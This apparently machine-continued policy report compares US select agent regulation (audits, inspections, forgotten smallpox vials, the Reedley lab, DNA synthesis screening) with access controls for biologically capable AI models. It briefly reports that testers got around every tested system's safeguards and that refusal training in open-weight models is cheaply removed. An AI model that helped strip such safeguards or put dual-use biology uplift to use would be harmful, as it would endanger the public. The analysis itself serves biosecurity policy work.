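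The three recommendations still open in April 2025 all concern HHS. GAO wanted the department to require its agencies to report laboratory incidents and inspection results to senior department officials. HHS replied that its agencies can share this information through a council, and in 2024 it added a voluntary reporting system for employees. Neither makes reporting compulsory. HHS laboratories must still report select agent incidents to the program, as all others do, but nine years after the audit the department had not required them to report incidents to its own senior officials.

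### British, Canadian and German oversight

Britain avoids part of the conflict of interest by giving oversight to an independent government agency for health and safety. Britain and Canada also regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens, according to GAO, and concentrate on biological safety, because laboratory accidents led them to regulate. The American system grew out of two crimes, so it covers a shorter list of pathogens and concentrates on security.

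Germany's approach is closer to the British and Canadian one. Morse traces its safety laws to the Reich Epidemic Act of 1900, which required scientists to have certain qualifications and a state licence to work with dangerous pathogens. Germany was therefore licensing individual scientists, mainly for competence, about a century before the United States began checking them.

A safety regulator and a security regulator can rank the same organism differently. The World Health Organization's system sorts organisms into four risk groups by how dangerous they are to laboratory workers and the community. In Morse's version, *Clostridium botulinum*, the source of botulinum toxin, is only in group 2, alongside common causes of skin infections and cold sores, but the United States puts it in Tier 1. The anthrax bacterium shares group 3 with the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and typhoid, neither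 of which is a select agent.

Most of the known incidents are accidents, which is a reason to favour the broader safety approach. GAO presented Britain and Canada as examples of different ways to organise oversight, but did not show that their laboratories have fewer accidents or thefts.

### Inspections

According to HHS OIG, CDC carried out 500 inspections between 2013 and 2015 and visited all 275 entities at least once. Inspectors recorded 8,111 possible violations, with a median of 22 per entity and at least two at every entity. Security accounted for 29% of these and biosafety for 31%. A violation can be anything from a small error in a document to work with an agent in an unapproved room, so the total is a poor measure of how much danger there was. CDC took formal action against 14% of the entities.

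Unannounced inspections are probably the best test of everyday practice. CDC aimed to make about 30% of its inspections unannounced. It fell short in 2013 and 2014, when it prioritized announced visits for training, but exceeded the target in 2015. CDC's part of the oversight cost about $21.5 million in fiscal year 2016.

Formal penalties have become rarer since 2015. That year, the Federal Select Agent Program suspended three registrations, and six entities agreed to corrective action plans. In 2023 and 2024 together, it suspended no registrations and revoked one, and one entity began a corrective action plan. The program cites the small number of compliance issues as evidence that most entities follow the rules. That could be true, since the entities still registered have had two decades of practice, but more lenient inspectors would also impose fewer penalties.

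The Federal Select Agent Program issues most of its inspection reports on time. Of the 164 final reports it issued in 2025, only 20 were late, and the program attributes all but one of those delays to a 43-day lapse in government funding. Inspectors also found two problems that required immediate action, and reported both to the entities within ten business days. Fast reports help laboratories fix faults sooner, but they don't show whether inspectors checked the right things.

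### Tracing, prosecuting and preventing

The evidence is strongest that the rules made it possible to trace who has dangerous pathogens. In 2001 CDC could not give the FBI a complete list of laboratories with anthrax bacteria. Today a national database lists the location of every registered entity, the agents it is allowed to have and the people with access to them. Entities also enter the strains they possess. The program uses this information in emergencies too. During 13 episodes of severe weather in 2015, it contacted 121 registered entities to ask whether they needed help securing or moving their agents, and none did.

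The database contains only what laboratories know about and enter, so it misses forgotten vials and samples that someone wrongly believes are dead. Unregistered laboratories can also bypass it by accident. In 2015 two of them sent select agents to a federal laboratory without authorisation, and the program found out because the recipient reported the unexpected packages.

The rules also made prosecution possible, although the government has achieved little with it. Prosecutors could convict Harris only of wire fraud, but knowingly possessing plague bacteria without registration is now a crime in itself. Morse cites this legal basis for prosecution as one of the main benefits the rules were meant to provide. But the ricin case against William Christopher Gibbs failed because of a drafting error, and when the FBI investigated eight losses in 2016, it found no sign of a crime. The law may still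 deter people even though it is seldom used, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The claim that the rules prevented attacks has the weakest support. Statistics can't settle the question, so the best argument for the claim rests on how the rules work. Harris obtained plague bacteria with a forged letterhead and a phone call. A buyer who tried that today would need a federal registration, and the supplier would need the program's approval before shipping. These requirements have quite likely stopped or discouraged someone in the past two decades, though nobody can point to a case. They would not have stopped someone like Ivins, who already had access.

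## What did a list of named pathogens fail to cover?

The select agent rules require registration and FBI checks only for laboratories that have a listed pathogen, so a laboratory with an equally dangerous unlisted one needs neither. Even for listed agents, the rules work poorly where the government has no way of noticing that someone has one. This can happen when the agent is collected from nature, made from synthetic DNA, or left in a freezer since before the rules existed.

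With a list, scientists can look up whether they need a registration, and prosecutors don't have to prove how dangerous a substance is, only what it is and that the defendant knowingly held it without registration. But courts read lists literally. The ricin case against William Christopher Gibbs failed because of a wrong section number, although nobody doubted that Congress meant to cover ricin.

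Regulators sometimes keep a category they consider wrong because it is easier to enforce. In 2024 HHS proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while leaving the toxin in. HHS concluded in the Federal Register that the bacteria do not meet the Tier 1 standard, but it kept them there. Removing them would have required laboratories to follow one set of rules for the bacteria and another for the toxin, and inspectors would have had trouble deciding which applied.

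Monkeypox virus raised a similar problem. The select agent rules exclude one of its two main variants, but the usual diagnostic tests do not distinguish between them, so a sample whose variant is unknown counts as a select agent.

### Pathogens in nature

The law exempts an agent in its natural environment as long as nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted it. Morse notes that without this exemption, a landowner could have been in trouble for having a plague-infected rodent on the property. APHIS's January 2024 proposal, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, gives the example of a poultry flock with avian influenza. The farmer does not need a registration for the sick birds, but if a research facility buys some to infect healthy birds, the rules apply to the study and its animals.

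Someone who isolates a listed agent from nature without a registration therefore breaks the same law as someone who buys one illegally, but can do it without anyone else knowing. Police found Larry Wayne Harris's plague bacteria only because his supplier's staff grew suspicious. If a person never orders anything or applies for a registration, the program has nothing to check. Morse mentions a debate over whether the rules would stop someone with microbiological training from isolating an agent this way, and it is hard to see how they could, except by deterrence.

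The size of this gap depends on the agent. Securing laboratory stocks closes off nearly all of the existing supply of smallpox, which no longer circulates anywhere, but only part of the supply of anthrax and plague, which still occur in animals.

### Synthetic DNA

DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus already counts as a select agent, so a laboratory that made such a virus from scratch would need the same registration as one that received it by mail. But the program approves transfers of select agents, not orders for pieces of DNA, so it would probably learn about the virus only if the laboratory reported it.

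It can also be unclear whether an altered organism still counts as the one on the list. When HHS extended its Ebola entry to the whole genus in 2024, one commenter asked it to say explicitly that any sufficiently similar strain was covered, including artificial ones. HHS declined, replying that anything classified as a member of the genus is covered. That works for a newly discovered natural relative, but it is less clear whether the entry covers an engineered virus that nobody has classified.

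Another commenter asked HHS to oversee genetic material that could be used, in whole or in part, to create select agents. HHS made no change, but it acknowledged that dangerous agents are becoming easier to synthesize and promised to review the risk. A third commenter wanted to replace the list with a "tiered, risk-based program". HHS answered that the statute requires a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review.

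Regulators can list engineered organisms that they anticipate. In November 2021, HHS listed viruses made by deliberately adding certain genetic material from the first SARS coronavirus to the one that causes Covid-19. This entry describes how a virus was made as well as what it is, so it covers a class of viruses, including ones that do not exist yet.

### Forgotten vials

The program has counted at least 100 finds of unregistered material since 2003, or about five a year. That rate is weak evidence of how much remains undiscovered, because people mostly find old vials when they move or clean out a laboratory.

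The best-known find, described in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Report to the Commissioner* (2016), was in a cold storage room that FDA used on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. On 1 July 2014, a senior FDA scientist preparing to move laboratories looked into 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 sealed glass vials, and he read "Variola", the scientific name for smallpox virus, on one of the labels. According to FDA, he recalled that the room had not been empty when he started using it in 1992.

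CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab* reported that the smallpox vials appeared to date from the 1950s. CDC's tests later found live virus in two of them. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, may hold smallpox virus. Duke Science & Society's *More than smallpox found in NIH storage room* reported that the boxes also contained dengue virus and bacteria that cause spotted fever. A senior FDA official called it "unacceptable" that nobody had found the vials earlier.

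A Tier 1 agent, probably the most tightly controlled virus in the world, sat in a government building through every registration deadline. No rule about possession could have caught this, because the people responsible did not know they had it, but a search of every freezer might have found it.

In December 2024 the agencies finalised only the changes to the list and left the proposed requirement to report such finds for a later rule. Institutions had often reported these finds on the form for thefts, losses and releases. The agencies planned a separate form, which would also help them assess violations. That gives anyone who finds an old vial a reason to sterilise it and not report it.

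### Reedley

In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. A company that sold medical test kits was running a hidden, unlicensed laboratory inside. When local, state and federal officials searched it in 2023, they found about a thousand mice and containers labeled with the names of at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite.

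CDC's inspectors reported no sign of select agents. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigated the case, complained in November 2023 that CDC had refused to test the samples, even though many were unlabeled or labeled in code. The committee also reported that the laboratory had a freezer marked "Ebola". Nobody has shown that it held Ebola virus, but without tests, CDC's finding rests largely on the company's own labels.

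If CDC was right, Reedley was not a failure of the select agent rules at all, because the company had nothing on the list. The gap is wider than that. A private laboratory that takes no federal research money and holds only unlisted pathogens can operate without any federal body having licensed it to hold them. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the laboratory over misbranded test kits and false statements, not over the pathogens. (Open-weight AI models create a similar problem, since a developer cannot register people who have already downloaded one.)

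### How slowly the list moves

The agencies must review the list every two years, but the review that led to the 2025 changes took nearly five. They asked for comments in March 2020, and CDC's advisory committee held seven meetings on them, the last in December 2020. The agencies did not publish a proposal until January 2024, and the changes took effect on 16 January 2025. APHIS interprets the two-year requirement leniently, noting that it began the review within two years of completing the previous one.

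New pathogens can go unlisted even longer. SARS caused an international outbreak in 2003, but CDC did not add its virus to the list until 2012. In the same rule, CDC added Chapare virus, identified after an outbreak in Bolivia in 2003 and 2004, and Lujo virus, identified after one in southern Africa in 2008. The agencies can act faster, as they did with the SARS hybrids. HHS listed those in November 2021, before publishing a final rule with its reasons in March 2023.

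The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* summarises what changed in January 2025. The last column of the table is based on explanations from HHS and APHIS.

| Agent | Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three species of *Brucella* | Removed | Easier research on vaccines and tests, lower disease-control costs for governments and farmers |
| African horse sickness virus | Removed | Cheaper shipping, more sharing of samples |
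| *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a crop parasite | Removed | Cheaper shipping, more sharing of samples |
| Conotoxins, from cone snails | Laboratories may hold more without registering | More research |
| Nipah virus | Moved to Tier 1 | Stricter security, at little cost because all eight holders already had other Tier 1 agents |

*Brucella* was the most important of these. In July 2024, 112 of the 236 registered entities (47%) had approval to hold at least one of the three *Brucella* species. Of the 335 comments that HHS received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the species from the list.

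The few objections were about laboratory safety. According to HHS in the Federal Register, one commenter said that *Brucella* causes more laboratory infections than any other pathogen that clinical laboratories report to public health laboratories, and feared that hospitals would stop reporting exposures once it was off the list. HHS replied that brucellosis rarely spreads between people, that antibiotics treat it, and that it usually kills only 1–2% of untreated patients. These are good reasons to think *Brucella* would make a poor weapon, but they don't address the concern about reporting. If a worker caught brucellosis today, as one did at Texas A&M in 2006, the university would not have to tell the select agent program, although doctors would still report the disease to health authorities.

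Removing *Brucella* from the list did little for laboratories that were already registered. Only three entities held *Brucella* and no other listed pathogen. The other 109 had to stay registered, and HHS expected no change in their costs. The main savings go to laboratories that had avoided registering. HHS estimated that a first registration takes 12 hours of work a week for eight months, or about 384 hours, and costs $29,069. CDC allows five hours for the application form. The $29,069 covers only wages, but HHS doubled wages to account for benefits and overheads when it calculated its own costs. On the same basis, registration would cost about $58,000.

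The larger benefit of removing a pathogen from the list is supposed to be more research. The final rule, APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), cites valley fever as a precedent. The fungus that causes it came off the list in October 2012, and APHIS reports that more research and better public outreach followed. That is encouraging, though APHIS did not try to show that the removal caused the additional research.

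The case for listing African horse sickness virus was stronger. A commenter pointed out that the United States has insects that can spread the disease, that the disease kills many of the horses it infects, and that importing the right vaccine could take months. APHIS did not dispute most of this. It answered that a pathogen belongs on the list if someone is likely to use it for bioterrorism, and that a terrorist is unlikely to choose a disease that needs insects to spread. The list deliberately leaves out some dangerous diseases because it was designed to stop attacks rather than outbreaks in general.

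Delisted agents are still partly regulated. Laboratories need an APHIS permit to move *Brucella*, and a new permit costs $150. Federal guidance still recommends high containment, but it is not legally binding, and nobody has to pass an FBI check to work with the bacteria.

### Sequence and function

An obvious alternative is to regulate what an organism can do instead of what it is called. Any genome that would make a pathogen as dangerous as a select agent would then fall under the rules, whether or not anyone had seen it before. (Developers face a similar choice between tying access tiers to particular AI models and tying them to measured capabilities.)

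The National Research Council concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that regulating pathogens by traits predicted from their genomes was not feasible then or in the foreseeable future. Scientists could not reliably predict from a genome alone whether an organism would cause disease or spread between people, because those traits depend on interactions among many genes and on the host and environment. Danger is also a matter of degree, which makes it hard to draw the clear boundary that a law needs.

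The council suggested a more modest use of sequences, in which regulators could keep the named list but use sequence data to define what counts as each agent. This would help with synthetic and altered versions. Separately, sequences that might be dangerous could be given a "yellow flag", which would prompt a closer look without making possession a crime.

Prediction has improved a great deal since then. AI can now predict the structures of most proteins, and in September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for working viruses that infect only bacteria. This was remarkable engineering, but only 16 of roughly 300 designs worked, and a criminal law would need more reliable predictions. Predicting how a new virus would behave in people is even harder, partly because there is much less data to learn from.

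The yellow flag looks much more practical than it did in 2010, because a false alarm leads to a phone call instead of a prosecution. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists will miss AI-generated agents over time. It recommends a similar approach for companies that sell synthetic DNA, with orders sorted into risk tiers according to what the sequences do. There is some evidence that improving screening helps. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed some proteins of concern that AI had redesigned, then worked with the software's makers on updates that caught most of them.

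### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers are well placed to notice a suspicious customer, as Harris's supplier was in 1995. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups then developed screening software, which suppliers used voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House required researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, as a condition of federal life sciences funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A year later an executive order told agencies to revise or replace that framework.

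The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

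Customers must let the supplier verify their identity. The supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

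The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers' own assurances about their screening are no longer enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, will test screening systems and try to fool them. It will also maintain a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them, so the policy moves partly beyond names.

Unlike the select agent rules, the policy does not require customers to register with the government or pass an FBI check. This makes it much less burdensome for ordinary biologists, most of whose orders will go through without further review.

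But the policy binds only those who take federal money, so a privately funded operation like the one in Reedley could presumably ignore it. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

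*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, gives several biosecurity experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though not impossible for a determined buyer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy these back.

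Congress could extend screening to everyone, and bills to do so are pending in both chambers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). One risk of industry support is that established firms may shape the rules to suit themselves. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists such regulatory capture among the main challenges. She also argues that if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to Americans, many might adopt screening without a treaty.

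## How far is an AI model like a dangerous pathogen?

A model that stays on its developer's computers is in some ways easier to control than a select agent, because the developer can see every request and cut off any user. An open-weight model is harder to control than any vial of a pathogen. It is more like a pathogen that still circulates in nature, because locking up one copy achieves little. How much vetting can achieve therefore depends heavily on how long the best closed models stay ahead of the best open-weight ones. In December 2026 that lead was about three months.

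### Vials and weights

Anyone who steals a vial of plague bacteria has to get into the building, and the inventory is then one vial short. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, leaves the original where it was. The difference is a little smaller because bacteria multiply. A thief can take a small sample and grow more, so a complete count of vials doesn't prove that nothing has left the building. But the thief has to keep a stolen culture alive and hidden, while copies of a model can spread to thousands of computers within days, and nobody can recall them.

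People who use a model through an API never receive the weights. Similarly, when a drug company pays a contract research firm to test its anthrax vaccine, the firm keeps the bacteria and sends back the results. The model's provider can also log each request, which gives it a much fuller record of what its users do than the Federal Select Agent Program gets of what laboratories do from occasional inspections.

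Fewer than 9,000 people had approval to access select agents at the end of 2024, while popular AI models have many millions of users. At the 2024 rate of 4,210 approvals a year, clearing a million users would take about 240 years. The FBI check could presumably go much faster with more staff. The institution's own vetting would be harder to scale up, because it costs $2,000 a person, or $2 billion for a million users.

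A select agent also has a name, and a laboratory can test whether a vial contains it. An AI developer has to test each new release to find out what the model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that its Mythos 5 fell short of the level needed to help create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September decision and pointed out that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts.

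Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to different users with different safeguards. A list of restricted models would therefore have to specify the safeguards as well as the name.

### What a developer can control

The select agent rules mostly control possession and transfer. An AI developer has more places to intervene, and some have no close equivalent in a laboratory.

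| Point of control | Closest equivalent in the select agent rules |
|---|---|
| Weights | Possession of the agent |
| Requests | Permission for a particular experiment |
| Answers | Transfer of material |
| Tools an AI agent may operate | Access to the laboratory |
| Training data | Exclusion of weakened strains from the rules |

Holding a model's weights is like possessing a pathogen because the holder can use the model for anything and remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights is like transferring a pathogen to everyone at once, without checking any recipient. Answering a user's question is a much smaller transfer because the user gets one piece of help rather than the whole model, but the provider can't take the answer back.

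Checking requests is more like reviewing restricted experiments, except that software does it in seconds. The checks are not reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested systems released up to October 2025 and found a way around the safeguards of every one, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed ten minutes to get around one system's safeguards, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later. Seven hours is a long time by the standards of a Tier 1 laboratory, where barriers only have to delay an intruder until guards arrive. But the delay helps only if someone is watching the requests and can respond.

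Tools let a model act as well as advise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. A model with that kind of equipment is closer to a laboratory worker than to a reference book. But a model can't go through the FBI's fingerprint check, so any approval would have to cover the person who operates it.

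Training data is the least certain of the five. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and Chan and colleagues report that it gained a modest ability to analyse one of them. Leaving out data can make a model safer, but not permanently if other people have the weights.

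### How much do models help?

In August 2026 Anthropic stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", defined as capabilities they could not find anywhere else. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, therefore pass dual-use biology requests to a less capable model, Opus 5. The statement includes no measurement of the uplift. Anthropic wrote it to explain to biologists why it had blocked so many of their questions, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than of the size of the uplift.

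Anthropic's reports on individual models are more specific about who might benefit. In June, the company thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

The largest trial in a real laboratory found much less, though it used older models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All participants could use the internet and had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus.

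In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, which is too few to tell whether the models slightly hindered novices or doubled their chances.

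Trials on computers show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials, reports that this one had 57 novices and used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. It also lists two earlier laboratory trials, with only eight and ten participants.

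Both of the larger trials used models from around 2025, so the type of task probably explains most of the difference. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Getting an experiment to work takes more than answering such questions, especially for someone who doesn't know what to ask.

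But poor laboratory skills may not have been the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right materials and the right method. The hands-on work had seemed to defeat most of the group, because 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials and only 12 succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate from 21% to 41%.

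The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. That finding is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but it doesn't measure the uplift, because a novice can fail even with correct instructions.

Other, less complete evidence points the same way. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. It also reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but gives no success rates or control group. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too much on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

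All of this concerns beginners, but Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The select agent rules deal mostly with trained scientists, and the man whom the FBI blames for the anthrax letters would have needed little help from a model. Vetting AI users has to cover a much wider group, including people who would lack the skill to cause harm without a model.

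### The open-weight lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same overall score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

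Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare for questions they have seen, in which case the shorter estimates make open-weight models look better than they are.

None of these estimates is specific to biology, but they are still worrying. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo have both now reached the level of Fable 5, which Anthropic said could provide significant uplift. Either model may still be less useful than Fable 5 to someone planning an attack. If they are just as useful, the safeguards on Fable 5 delayed that person by about five months at most, from its release in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November.

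Open-weight developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its first open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove this training, and a developer cannot repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

### When vetting takes as long as the lag

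The FBI check for select agents takes between one and a few months, about as long as the current lag between a closed model's release and that of an equally capable open-weight model. Suppose a biologist applies on the day a closed model comes out. If vetting takes *V* months and the lag is *L* months, the biologist can use the closed model for (*L* − *V*) / *L* of the lag, or for none of it if vetting takes longer than the lag.

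| Time for vetting | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| One month | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Three months | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Six months | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Slower vetting delays an attacker only if the extra time helps to identify them. Someone who fails the check, or never applies, gets the capability when the open-weight model is released. The extra weeks mostly shorten the time in which honest users have the capability and attackers don't.

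This is a strong argument against vetting people again for every model. If approval for AI models lasted three years, as it can for select agents, a three-month check would take up only 8% of that period. An approved biologist could then use each new model on the day it came out, while everyone else stayed about three months behind. Reviewing each new project would bring the delays back, as happens when registered laboratories want to change their research.

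Sometimes there is hardly any time to vet users before a model's weights are released. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot first offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November. Even a two-week check on users would have been pointless, because the weights were due before it could finish.

The value of the delay also depends on how others use it. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments can strengthen their defences before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Three months is short for this. The new American policy on DNA screening will take eleven months from publication to come into full effect. Once an open-weight model can help a novice complete a particular harmful task, restricting closed models no longer offers much protection against that task. It can only delay access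 to more advanced capabilities that come later.

There is no lag for many biological AI tools, because their developers publish them from the start. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### Licensing information

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because all of these bring great benefits and could also cause mass destruction. They want governments to track advanced AI chips and protect model weights from theft, and they want AI companies to screen for malicious use much as DNA suppliers do. Their proposal is most convincing on chips, because governments can count physical objects. They are less confident about users, and list validating know-your-customer information among the problems that have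 no neat technical solution.

Controlling chips would do little to limit access to biological AI tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training one popular protein-folding model would have cost about $10,000, using eight chips for four weeks. Academic groups and small companies around the world build such tools, and many of them regard open publication as part of good science. US export controls, which might otherwise restrict the tools, largely exempt published information and fundamental research.

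Sceptics can also point out that the select agent rules have never governed knowledge. A scientist needs approval to hold Ebola virus, but not to read about it or teach a course on it. If a model's answers are just information, licensing its users looks more like licensing library readers than registering laboratories.

A model is useful because, unlike a library, it can respond to a particular user's mistakes and keep answering until an experiment works. This makes it more like a consultant, and governments license many professional services. That is a good argument for vetting people who use a model through an API, where the provider can refuse to serve them. Moulange and colleagues have doubts about regulating biological tools, but they also recommend know-your-customer checks and controlled access. The argument doesn't extend to downloaded models, which work just as well for people without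 a licence.

A government could instead require developers to get a licence before they publish weights, much as the select agent program requires approval for transfers. But the licence would have to bind Chinese developers too to make much difference, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. If the United States had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, the overall lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro and any other foreign model ahead of Ergo, it would have been about six months.

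## How do AI developers control access to biological capabilities today?

OpenAI and Anthropic block some biology requests from the general public but allow them for organisations they have vetted. They mostly vet the organisation itself, and OpenAI leaves customers to check their own staff. The select agent rules screen individuals much more strictly, but AI developers can monitor use far more closely. The US government also helps decide who gets Anthropic's most capable models, under rules it has not published.

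### OpenAI

OpenAI gives biologists more access to biological capabilities by relaxing the safeguards on its ordinary models or by letting them use GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for the life sciences.

The first program relaxes safeguards for a small group. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, where the same knowledge could help or harm people. The models still refuse anything associated with weaponization, and OpenAI keeps monitoring for abuse.

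Trusted Access for Biology Research also covers OpenAI's ordinary models, but organisations apply through a public form. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, a real affiliation and the authority to speak for the organisation. Larry Wayne Harris's supplier skipped these checks in 1995. The research must also fit the organisation's mission, and the organisation may use the program only for the work in its approved application. Approved work can include vaccine development, public health, data analysis and supervised teaching.

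The terms on insiders are close to the select agent rules. On the form, the customer confirms that it has ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. That person's job resembles the responsible official's. The customer must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, the same deadline a responsible official has to contact CDC about a loss.

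But the customer confirms all this by ticking boxes. OpenAI can demand more documents, but its terms do not provide for inspections. They call for background checks only "where appropriate", which seems to let the customer decide when they are needed.

OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and can change the terms by posting new ones. The terms set no expiry date, so approval apparently lasts until OpenAI withdraws it. Customers must also cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses their credentials to break the terms, which university lawyers may well hesitate to accept. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this clause are exempt.

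OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, at first only to business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply.

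OpenAI and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences. Its best attempt out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at designing new ones. If the experts' scores came from single attempts, this comparison overstates the model's relative ability. On a separate benchmark of 11 research tasks, the restricted model at launch beat GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, on only 6.

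The fourth program, Rosalind Biodefense, gives free access to teams that build defences against outbreaks, such as early-warning systems. OpenAI invites applications from around the world and separately extends access to selected US government and allied partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The first participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development.

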